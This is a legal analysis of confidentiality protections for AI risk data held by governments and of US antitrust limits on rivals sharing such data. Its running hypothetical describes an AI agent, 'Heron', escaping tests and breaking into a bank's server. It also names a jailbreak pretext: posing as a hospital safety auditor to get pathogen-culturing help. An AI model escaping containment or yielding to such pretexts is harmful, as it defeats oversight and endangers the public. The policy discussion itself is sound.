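The right recipients also depend on the kind of secrecy. Rivals' security teams are among those who most need to hear about a new jailbreak, but the public should not hear about it until developers have fixed it. Rivals should not see an unreleased model's score until at least its release. Elicitation methods fall under both kinds of secrecy, because a technique that improves a competitor's product may also get more dangerous help out of a model. If a developer marks all of this "confidential" without saying why, an intermediary can't tell that it may give rivals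 the jailbreak but not the score.

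## What protects a developer's secrets once a government holds them?

A developer that gives risk data to a private intermediary can set its terms by contract. Government records are subject to laws about who may read them, and a developer can't simply negotiate an exemption from those laws.

Suppose developer A voluntarily sends a US federal agency its full report on the Heron escape, including the hacking score, the elicitation method, the planned release date and the name of the bank. A month later, a newspaper asks the agency for all its records on AI agents escaping from tests.

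### The newspaper's request

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including a rival developer, ask a federal agency for records without giving a reason. The agency must hand them over unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts (Varadarajan 2024), so it can't withhold the whole Heron report to protect one paragraph.

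Exemption 4 is the most important one for companies. It covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a "person" (which includes a company).

"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning here than in the statutes that let companies sue each other. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, which mainly covers the law up to the end of 2022, two federal appeals courts require a trade secret to be directly linked to the process of making a product. One of them held that facts about which airbags a car has and how they perform are not trade secrets. By that reasoning, Heron's score isn't a trade secret either, though the elicitation method might be. A would have to rely on the second category for most of the report.

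Its first difficulty would be showing that a safety report is commercial. The federal appeals court in Washington, which decides many of these cases, reads the word broadly, but it held in 2023 that information does not become commercial just because disclosing it would cause commercial harm or embarrassment. Trial courts have reached different results on records that resemble risk data. One found that a bank's report on its own compliance with sanctions and money-laundering rules was commercial. Another was not persuaded that information about Volkswagen's compliance programme was. A third ordered an aviation regulator to treat information about medical emergencies on flights as non-commercial, because the emergencies were chance events that happened to occur on an airline's planes. The newspaper's lawyer would argue that an agent's escape during a test was also a chance event.

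A would do better to cite *Critical Mass*, a case about pooled safety data. American nuclear utilities prepared safety reports through an institute, which gave them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A campaign group then asked for copies. The appeals court found the reports commercial because disclosure could materially affect the utilities' fortunes, even though the institute made no profit. In 1992 the court added that commercial information a company gives voluntarily is confidential if the company doesn't customarily release it. The Frontier Model Forum or a similar body could make the same argument for a joint report by its members.

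The agency must also have obtained the information from someone outside the federal government. A summary of A's data qualifies, and so can a ratio that an agency calculates from companies' figures, but the agency's own test results may not. In a 1969 case, the Veterans Administration had tested hearing aids with its own staff and equipment, and the court held that the results did not come from a "person". If A let a federal agency test Heron directly, the scores might have less protection under Exemption 4 than scores A produced itself. The point isn't settled, because a later court protected inspectors' observations of a company's raisins.

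### What "confidential" means since 2019

For decades, a company that wanted to keep information it had to submit confidential usually needed to show that its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, wanted to know how much individual shops received through the federal food-stamp programme. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. The shops met both conditions, so the Court did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

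Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. He argued that otherwise business and government could keep information from the public whenever both wished to.

Harm is still partly relevant because, since 2016, FOIA has required agencies to foresee harm before they withhold most exempt records. The Department of Justice guide reports that a federal appeals court in New York looks for harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, and trial judges in Washington have taken a similar approach. A judge in California considered the information's loss of privacy to be enough harm. A would be wise to explain the harm for each field, which is easy for the release date but hard for the fact that an engineer left a network rule open.

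The developer should also keep evidence that it restricts access to the report, and ask the agency for a written promise of confidentiality. Courts may infer a promise from an agency's conduct, but several have held that companies lose the exemption if the agency announces in advance that it will disclose what they send.

### If the agency itself wants to publish

Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but does not forbid the agency from publishing it. That prohibition comes mainly from the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute. An official who makes an unauthorised disclosure can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and removed from office. The Act also covers information about a company's processes, operations, "style of work" and confidential statistics.

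The Trade Secrets Act applies only to disclosures "not authorized by law", so Congress can permit publication by passing another statute. Before *Argus Leader*, the appeals court in Washington treated the Act as covering at least everything in Exemption 4, so an agency usually had to withhold whatever the exemption allowed it to withhold. *Argus Leader* broadened Exemption 4 in 2019, and it is unclear whether the Act still covers all of it.

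A can't bring a prosecution, and under *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) it can't sue an official under the Act. But it can file a reverse-FOIA suit, which asks a court to stop an agency from releasing the report unlawfully. A 1987 presidential order generally requires agencies to warn the company before a release, which gives it time to sue.

### Monsanto and the promise made at submission

If Congress changes the law after A has submitted its report, A may still have a claim under the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court held that this rule protects trade secrets to the extent state law treats them as property.

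Monsanto made pesticides and had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in order to register its products. In 1978 Congress let the EPA disclose much of such data and, subject to time limits and rules on payment, use it to assess competitors' products. The Court decided whether this was a taking by looking at what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

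- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide statute was silent about disclosure. The Court held that the Trade Secrets Act was no guarantee of confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and no claim.
- From then until 30 September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law barred the EPA from disclosing those secrets or using them for a rival's application. Breaking this promise would be a taking if the statute's arbitration scheme didn't adequately compensate Monsanto.
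- After that, the statute told companies in advance what the EPA could do with their data. A company that still submitted data in return for a registration had accepted those terms.

O'Connor, the one justice who dissented in part, thought that publishing the earliest data would be a taking too.

A therefore has good reason to care how the promise is worded. If a statute assures A that the agency will keep the elicitation method secret and use it only to study risk, and Congress later orders the agency to publish it, A has a good claim. If the statute allows the agency from the outset to publish whatever public safety requires, A probably has none. Even a successful claim may not restore secrecy once the method is published. The Court would not stop the EPA from using Monsanto's data, because Monsanto could seek payment afterwards.

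The government could avoid most such claims by announcing broad disclosure terms from the start. But Monsanto received a registration in return for its data, and the United States has no comparable licence for frontier models. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to treat the ability to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for a company's property. A law that made developers publish trade secrets merely because they sell AI models might face the same objection.

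xAI, the developer of Grok, has already brought one such challenge against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used to build generative AI systems. xAI argues that the forced disclosure is an unconstitutional taking of trade secrets, according to LawAI. In March 2026 a federal judge found the takings claim unlikely to succeed as xAI had written it. The judge accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found the complaint too abstract, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the judge refused to block the law and that xAI has appealed. The ruling gives little indication of how a court would treat a developer that identified a particular secret, such as A's method.

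### Two statutes that promise more

A would have stronger protection under Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute requires or specifically permits the agency to withhold. A statute passed since late 2009 must cite the exemption to qualify. The agency doesn't have to show that the information is commercial, and the foreseeable-harm rule makes an exception for Exemption 3, as FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* notes. Congress has used such statutes to encourage companies to report dangers, and two of them could cover parts of A's report.

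The older one is the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which created a category called Protected Critical Infrastructure Information. A company voluntarily sends the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids or banks, and asks for protection. Federal and state open-records laws then don't apply to the submission, and the company keeps its trade secret protection. If the company sent the information in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil case without the company's written consent. Officials may use it to protect infrastructure, pursue crimes or inform Congress. An official who knowingly discloses it unlawfully can go to prison for up to a year.

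The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a method of breaking into a system, and defensive measures against them. It protects sharing between companies as well as with the government, and includes an antitrust exemption. Its other main protections, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), are that shared information is exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws, and that a company doesn't waive privilege or trade secret protection by sharing it. Federal agencies may use the information for cybersecurity purposes, to respond to threats of death or serious harm, and to investigate certain crimes, including fraud and espionage. The law firm therefore slightly overstates the protection when it says that the Act limits agencies to cybersecurity purposes.

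The 2015 Act restrains regulators more than the 2002 Act does. Federal, state and local authorities may not use what a company shares to regulate or punish its lawful activities, although they may draw on it when developing cybersecurity rules. The Act also blocks lawsuits over the sharing itself, but it doesn't stop Northway Bank from suing A over the break-in.

Neither statute covers the whole Heron report. The agent's route into the bank's server would probably qualify under both. The escape rate, the release date and the agent's reasoning are harder to describe as cyber threat indicators, and a test of Heron's knowledge of pathogens would almost certainly fall outside the 2015 Act. A would have to split its report and rely on Exemption 4 for much of it. The 2002 Act also protects only voluntary submissions, so it can't cover an incident report that the same agency has the power to demand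 and does demand.

### Is the 2015 Act in force in December 2026?

The Act lapses after 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, which it had not done by mid-November.

The original Act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it in November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026, and renewed it in February, retroactive to the original expiry (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). That renewal changed only the expiry date and left the protections unchanged, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). A stopgap funding law then extended the Act to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

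The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. But MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that a vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed 50 to 46 in July. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), dated 17 November, calls the defence bill's future uncertain. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has separately held up a long renewal over free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

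The expiry clause preserves the protections for information shared while the Act was in force. Indicators that A sends on 10 December stay protected, but if A sends them on the 12th, during a lapse, their protection depends on Congress again renewing the law retroactively. This uncertainty also affects the government's own plans for AI. Industry groups quoted by Federal News Network say Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, depends on the Act. The 2002 Act has no expiry date.

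### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, separates what developers publish from what they report in confidence. A developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

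The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 the Office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The report must not compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

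A report that California sends to a federal agency becomes subject to FOIA, and the state exemption doesn't bind that agency. FOIA's Exemption 4 may still apply, because a state government counts as a "person" under it.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They may exchange information with each other and issue warnings. Where necessary, they may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article has no procedure for redacting published reports and no rule for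 aggregated data.

The duty to delete data is unusual, and it is valuable because nobody can steal deleted data. But it could make pooling harder, because tracking trends over ten years requires old records. To keep those records, authorities would have to argue that long-term analysis is one of the purposes for which they collected the data.

### What the rules leave open

A company that reports a safeguard failure may worry more about being fined than about the failure becoming public. Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act limit disclosure, but they do not prevent an agency from using a company's report to investigate that company. SB 53 has no general ban on such use, and the attorney general, who may receive incident reports, also enforces the law. Article 78 expressly protects the effectiveness of inspections and investigations. A promise not to use a report for enforcement would probably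 make companies more candid about near misses, but it could also let a careless developer avoid penalties by reporting early.

The developer also has little control over who else in government reads its data. Under the 2015 Act, the Department of Homeland Security quickly passes indicators to several other departments, including Justice and Defense. FOIA does not allow agencies to withhold records from Congress, and a committee that obtains the Heron report may publish parts of it. Sending data abroad adds another set of disclosure rules, which A may never have considered when it submitted the data.

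Keeping the agency's files secret doesn't protect a developer from subpoenas. An exemption from FOIA is not in itself a privilege against giving evidence in court. A judge can order confidential handling, but may still let the other side's lawyers read the documents. Even the 2002 Act, which keeps the government's copy out of civil cases, lets litigants obtain the same facts elsewhere. If Northway sues, its lawyers can demand A's own logs.

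An agency can sometimes undo an accidental disclosure. The Department of Justice guide mentions a case in which an agency released a secret chemical formula by mistake, and a court temporarily barred the recipient from passing it on. Theft is harder to undo, because a foreign intelligence service won't obey an injunction. In January 2024 an intruder broke into a Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency system that held information about security at chemical plants. The agency, which also runs the 2002 Act's programme, found no evidence that the intruder had copied the data, but warned companies that the intruder might have had access to it. A central file of every developer's worst incidents would be a more attractive target than the chemical plant data.

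| Regime | Public disclosure | Use against the developer | Private lawsuits | Who else may receive the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act | Agency may withhold confidential commercial information, and often must | No general limit | No general bar on using the data | Congress, and others where the law allows |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (2002 Act) | Exempt from federal and state records laws | No direct use in civil cases without consent; criminal use allowed | Government's copy barred if sent in good faith; developer's own records are not | Federal and state bodies that protect infrastructure; Congress |
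| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (in force through 11 December 2026) | Exempt from federal and state records laws | No regulation of lawful activities; may inform cybersecurity rules and some prosecutions | No suits over the sharing itself; suits over the incident remain possible | Several federal departments, for listed purposes |
| California's SB 53 | Reports exempt from state records law; anonymised aggregates published from 2027 | No general limit | No general bar on using the data | For incident reports: legislature, governor, state agencies, federal government |
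| Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Duty of confidentiality; no rule on aggregates | Allowed for enforcing the Act | No specific bar | EU and national authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement |

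## When does US antitrust law forbid rivals to exchange information?

Sharing information with a competitor can violate antitrust law even when the developer's trade secrets remain protected. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits restraints of trade, but nearly every contract restrains trade to some degree, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read it as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints.

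Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A shop that copies the prices in a rival's window doesn't break it, because the two shops haven't agreed to anything. But two companies that arrange to send each other data have made an agreement, even if they promise nothing about how they will use the data. Whether that agreement is legal depends on what they send and how the exchange affects competition.

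Executives who fix prices can go to prison for up to ten years. Anyone who suffers a loss from an antitrust violation can also sue for three times that loss plus legal costs, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in its case against Agri Stats, which collects data from meat processors.

### Two theories of harm

Suppose two ferry companies carry trucks across the same strait and negotiate prices privately with haulage firms. Every Friday the ferry companies email each other the prices they plan to charge next month. In spring both raise prices by 12%, although traffic is falling.

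Nobody finds a written agreement, but a jury could treat the exchange as evidence that the companies secretly agreed to fix prices. The emails gave them a way to agree, and neither would normally raise its price when trucks are scarce unless it expected the other to follow. If the jury finds that they did agree, the per se rule applies, however reasonable the prices were.

The exchange can also be illegal without any agreement on prices. Suppose each company carries 100 trucks a day, charging $500 per truck at a cost of $200, so it earns $30,000 a day. A considers a month-long sale at $450, which would draw 30 trucks a day from B. If B doesn't notice until the month is over, A earns $32,500 a day (130 trucks at a margin of $250). If B sees the cut at once and matches it, A keeps its usual 100 trucks and earns $25,000 a day. If A reports its prices to B every evening, it will probably not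 hold the sale, and the haulage firms will go on paying $500.

The Justice Department calls this effect "softening competition". It adds that the same visibility helps an existing cartel catch members who cheat and makes a future cartel easier to run. It is also concerned about rivals exchanging production methods. Copying a rival's methods can help a less efficient company improve, but if every company can copy quickly, none has much reason to invest in better methods.

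When plaintiffs challenge the exchange itself, courts apply the rule of reason. The plaintiffs generally have to show that the companies have power in a definable market and that the exchange harms competition there. The companies can then argue that the exchange has benefits. Such a case takes years and requires economists on both sides, so even a company that expects to win has reason to avoid it.

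### From hardwood to salaries

The Supreme Court first struck down an information exchange in *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921). About 365 hardwood producers, which made about a third of the country's hardwood, reported every sale to their trade association, including the price and the buyer's name, along with their production, stocks and estimated future output. The association's statistician sent the figures to all of the producers with warnings against overproduction, and the members discussed the market at regular meetings. The Court found no explicit agreement on prices, but it held that the members had combined to restrict output and raise prices. It reasoned that genuine competitors don't send each other daily reports on the details of their business. Justice Brandeis dissented, partly because he thought small, scattered mills needed market information that large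 companies already had.

Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States*, the Court allowed an exchange among companies with a much larger share of their market. The 22 flooring makers produced about 70% of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring. Their association circulated average costs, freight rates and summaries of past sales, without current price quotations, and made much of the information public. The government could not show that the companies had agreed on prices or that the exchange had raised them.

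*United States v. Container Corp.* (1969) concerned a more informal exchange among eighteen companies that shipped about 90% of the cardboard boxes made in the south-eastern United States. When one asked a rival what it had last charged a particular customer, the rival usually answered because it expected the same favor later. The Court found a violation even though prices were falling and the number of box makers in the region had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. Boxes are much alike and customers need roughly the same number whatever they cost, so a seller that knew a rival's price tended to match it rather than undercut it. Three justices dissented because they thought the government had not proved harm to competition.

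After that decision it was unclear whether every exchange of prices was illegal per se. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), a criminal case, the Court held that exchanging price information is not illegal per se and can even make a market more competitive. It said courts should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and warned that exchanges of current prices are the most likely to cause harm. The defendants, makers of plasterboard, had phoned each other to check the prices they were offering to particular customers. They said they were trying to comply with a law against price discrimination, which lets a seller give one customer a discount to match a competitor's offer. The Court did not accept this as a general excuse for the calls, but it held that the convictions could not stand because the trial judge had told the jury to presume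 criminal intent if the calls had affected prices.

*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) is the clearest statement that an exchange can be illegal in itself. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies that she said employed 80 to 90% of the industry's managers, professionals and technical staff. The companies had exchanged current salaries and future salary budgets through surveys, and she alleged that this had held down pay. A consultant combined the figures, but according to Todd some of the results covered as few as three companies. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the federal appeals court in New York revived it, ruling that Todd did not have to allege that the companies had agreed on salaries. The court decided only that her allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed, not whether they were true.

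### What courts look at

These decisions, and the Justice Department's account of Agri Stats, give a fairly consistent set of factors:

- Market concentration: with three sellers, each can track the other two and respond to them. With 300 small sellers, a price cut by one hardly affects the rest.
- Age: last week's prices help a company respond to its rivals, and five-year-old prices usually don't. But the Justice Department points out that data several months old can still be current if customers renew their contracts only once a year.
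- Future plans: a company that knows what its rival intends to charge or produce next year can adjust before the rival has done anything. The salary budgets in *Todd* were worse than past salaries for this reason.
- Detail: a price charged to a named customer reveals more than an industry average. Averages and anonymous figures are not always safe, particularly if only a few companies contribute.
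- Public access: if customers or workers can see the same figures, they can use them to bargain. In *Todd* the employers had the salary data and the employees did not.

Reliability also increases the risk. Agri Stats took its figures from the processors' accounting systems and audited them, so a processor could trust what it read about its rivals. An honest, audited exchange is therefore more dangerous to competition than a careless one if it covers price, output or cost. The subject probably matters most, since companies compete on those three things.

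### Why safety is a weak defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. The association argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, making bridges and buildings less safe.

The Supreme Court rejected the argument without deciding whether it was true. Under the rule of reason, judges ask only whether an agreement helps or harms competition, because Congress already decided, in passing the Sherman Act, that competition is good for the public. The Court wrote that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that thinks competition makes its products unsafe has to ask Congress to change the law.

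Safety is still relevant. Suppose two elevator manufacturers tell each other about a flaw in a cable they both use. Customers get safer elevators, and the manufacturers still compete on price and design. They need no safety defence because they haven't restrained competition, and they can fairly describe a better product as a benefit to competition. But if they agree to stop selling their cheapest models because cheap elevators are dangerous, they have removed a choice that customers wanted, and their safety argument looks much like the engineers'.

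In a third, harder situation, the manufacturers test cables together and agree that neither will publish the results until both have checked them. Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, a court can allow a restriction that is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Eleven states and the District of Columbia argued in 2026 that a restriction doesn't qualify merely because it accompanies a lawful project, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. The doctrine would probably cover a promise to wait two weeks for a second check, but probably not a promise to release no new elevators in the meantime.

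One of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted about AI in November 2026 also warned that an agency may be doing something *Professional Engineers* rules out if it weighs lost competition against safety. Other industries could then ask the agency to weigh their own preferred social goals, the expert said.

### When the data goes through an intermediary

Rivals can still break these rules when they exchange data through a third party. The third party can remove names and combine figures, but it can also pass on messages that the rivals would otherwise send each other directly.

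In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors (the "spokes") collude through a company that deals with each of them separately (the "hub"). Separate contracts with the same supplier are ordinary business, so the competitors are liable to each other's customers for price-fixing only if there is also a "rim", an agreement among the competitors themselves. Plaintiffs can prove the rim indirectly, for instance by showing that each competitor joined because it knew the others would, and that each did things that made sense only if the others did them too.

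The government can sue an intermediary without relying on a price-fixing agreement, as it did with Agri Stats. Processors of chicken, pork and turkey sent Agri Stats their prices, costs and output, and received detailed reports that usually named the participating companies. A sales report might show a processor that its price for a particular pack of chicken breast was the fifth highest of six, and how much more it would earn by charging the national average. The processor could then raise the price without much fear of losing the customer, because most of its rivals already charged more. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to supermarkets and restaurants.

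The government's economist found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices that the reports marked as low as to cut prices that the reports marked as high. Controlling for other influences, he also found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% after processors stopped using Agri Stats. These findings come from one side's expert, and no court tested them at trial. Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* reports that Agri Stats denied all the allegations.

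The Justice Department and six states agreed to settle with Agri Stats in May 2026, days before trial. In September, Clough (2026) reported in *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* that the court had given final approval. Agri Stats must stop its sales reports and can publish only averages of most other data. Private plaintiffs also sued, and in November another judge approved about $90 million in settlements that turkey buyers had reached with Agri Stats and six producers (Wood, 2026, *Turkey Buyers Get Final OK For $90M In Price-Fixing Deals*).

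RealPage sold software that recommended rents to landlords. According to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, the Justice Department claimed that competing landlords gave RealPage current, non-public data on actual rents, occupancy and leases. A landlord who used the software didn't need to see rivals' rents, because they had already influenced the recommendation. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. Under the proposed terms, it could train its models on landlords' non-public data only if the data was at least a year old.

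### The casino hotels

Two appeals courts have ruled in cases about software that Cendyn, another vendor, provided to casino hotels. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld the dismissal of a suit over room rates in Las Vegas. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (July 2026), the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived a similar suit over Atlantic City.

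The Atlantic City guests alleged that each hotel fed current, non-public prices and occupancy figures into the software and received a recommended rate based partly on its competitors' data. The hotels accepted roughly 90% of the recommendations, and room rates rose while occupancy fell. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* reports that the software also discouraged employees from rejecting a rate by requiring a special override and scoring each hotel on how often it used one. The Third Circuit held that these facts, if true, plausibly showed an agreement among the hotels.

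The trial judge had objected that the guests didn't explain whether the software mixed the hotels' data. The appeals court decided that the guests didn't have to explain this before they had access to the defendants' documents, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos*. An intermediary that keeps its members' records apart therefore may not get a case dismissed at the start, even if the separation might eventually win it.

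The two rulings probably differ because the cases were different, though Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) say in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* that the rulings arguably conflict. By the time the Las Vegas suit reached the appeals court, the plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, and only the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn were at issue. The Supreme Court declined to review the Las Vegas ruling, and the Third Circuit has decided only that the Atlantic City suit can continue.

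Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (26 November 2026) concludes from the two cases that a claim survives if the software pools competitors' non-public information and fails otherwise. This is useful advice for a hotel, but it oversimplifies the law. The Third Circuit accepted that exchanges between competitors are not illegal per se, and it relied on several facts besides the pooling, including that rates rose while rooms stood empty. Pooled data about broken elevators wouldn't support the same inference of collusion.

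### The rules that the agencies withdrew

For almost thirty years companies had specific criteria to follow, in a "safety zone" for health care that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in 1993 and expanded in 1996. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party managed it, the data was more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each statistic. No provider could account for more than 25% of a statistic, and the results had to be general enough to hide individual figures.

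The minimum number of contributors is meant to prevent each one from working out another's figures. If only two hospitals contribute and the average wage for nurses is $40 an hour, a hospital that pays $38 can work out that the other pays $42. With five hospitals of similar size, each learns only what the other four pay on average. Companies in other industries followed the same conditions, although the agencies had written them for hospitals and doctors.

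The judgment that settled the Agri Stats case contains a newer set of numbers. Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026) calls the settlement the Justice Department's most detailed account so far of when comparing companies' data stops being lawful.

| | Health-care safety zone (1996) | Agri Stats judgment (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Allowed | No sales reports or non-public prices, apart from a subsidiary's more general reports |
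| Age of data | More than three months | 45 days on average, and 90 days for production decisions |
| Contributors | At least five | At least three for major statistics |
| Largest share of a statistic | 25% | 70% for major statistics |
| Access for customers | No rule | Most reports on sale to any interested US buyer |
| Status | Withdrawn in 2023 | Binds Agri Stats only |

The Agri Stats judgment sets looser numerical limits than the safety zone but is much stricter about prices and access. Another company can't safely copy its terms, because the judgment settles one dispute and protects no one else. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, thought it was too weak even for Agri Stats.

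The agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) covered every industry. They said that sharing information about prices, output, costs or strategic plans was more likely to raise concern than sharing less sensitive information, and that sharing current data, future plans or individual companies' figures was riskier than sharing old or combined data. Their own safety zone covered most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, but it did not protect agreements that were illegal per se.

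In an April 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the agencies distinguished technical information, such as a malware signature, from prices, output and business plans. They concluded that properly designed sharing of technical threat data was "not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (quoted by the law firm Pillsbury). They relied partly on a letter from 2000, in which the Justice Department told an electricity research institute that it did not intend to challenge a similar plan. The agencies issued the statement more than a year before Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, to which Mondaq links it, so the statement doesn't depend on that Act remaining in force.

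The Justice Department withdrew the health-care statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's antitrust division, called the guidance outdated. Her concern was partly that software can now be used to extract competitively useful information from old and combined data, so a fixed three-month limit wrongly reassures companies. That objection to the limit is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the agencies didn't set a better one.

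In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines too. They said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't address technologies such as AI and pricing algorithms. They advised companies to read the statutes and court decisions instead. Two FTC commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission and has said that his predecessors acted "entirely out of spite and resentment", according to the FTC.

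The 2014 cybersecurity statement is apparently still in effect. Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department alluded to it in September 2026 when he discussed cooperation on AI safety.

### Has anything replaced them?

On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, with information and data sharing among the suggested topics. They extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May. They did not publish a draft for comment.

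The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement by late November 2026. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. In answers the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published on 17 November, its experts' most common view was still that the agencies should issue guidance and that Congress should not pass an exemption.

The withdrawals of agency guidance did not change the law that courts apply. An exchange that was lawful under *Gypsum* and *Todd* in 2022 is probably lawful now, but a cautious lawyer can no longer cite guidance under which five contributors and data more than three months old are enough. New guidance would give companies such a standard again and might persuade some judges, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

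## Which exchanges of AI risk data would be lawful in the United States?

No US court appears to have ruled on an exchange of AI risk data between rivals, so any answer is a prediction from older cases. Developers can almost certainly share jailbreak signatures lawfully, but an agreement to delay their releases once a model passes a shared danger threshold would probably be illegal.

For the exchanges in between, Mondaq compares sharing model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques to the cybersecurity exchanges the agencies accepted in 2014. It places sharing model capabilities, release timing and the pace of innovation closer to what the law forbids. A dangerous-capability score fits both groups, because it measures both a danger and how good the product is.

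### Five exchanges, from safest to riskiest

Suppose developers A, B, C and D sell most of the frontier models in the United States, and A has not released its next model, Heron.

A jailbreak signature is the legally safest thing for them to exchange. Suppose developer A notices that users can get its current model to explain how to culture a pathogen by pretending to run a hospital safety audit, and it sends the others the wording. A plaintiff could say that all four models now refuse more requests, including some from real hospital auditors, so customers get less for their money. The developers would almost certainly win by arguing that the wording reveals nothing about prices, output or plans, and that each of them decided separately what to do with it.

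The plaintiff has a better argument if the developers exchange counts of past incidents, because the exchange may have stopped them competing on safety. Suppose A's agents escaped from tests 12 times last quarter. A plans to spend $40 million on better containment because it fears that B had only two escapes and will win over cautious customers such as banks. Then B privately reports 11, and A cancels the spending. The banks never see either number. The developers would reply that the counts are old and technical, and that comparing them helps everyone find common causes. The exchange is probably lawful. It would be legally safer if the developers also published the counts, since banks could then compare suppliers and A would again have a reason to spend the money.

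Exchanging dangerous-capability scores on released models is also probably lawful, though this is a little less certain. A plaintiff would point out that developers compete mainly on capability. The developers would respond that anyone with an account can run the same tests, so sharing the scores mostly saves a rival some work. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, both published their findings, which left customers as well informed as competitors. The defence is weaker for scores that outsiders can't reproduce, such as those from a version of the model without its safeguards.

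The same scores on unreleased models are the hardest to judge. If A's unreleased model, Heron, solves 31 of 40 hacking tasks and A learns that no rival's next model solves more than 18, A could hold Heron back until summer and keep selling its older model at the same price, with less worry that a rival might overtake it within weeks. The plaintiff would compare the scores to the salary budgets in *Todd*, which also concerned the future and weren't visible to the people affected.

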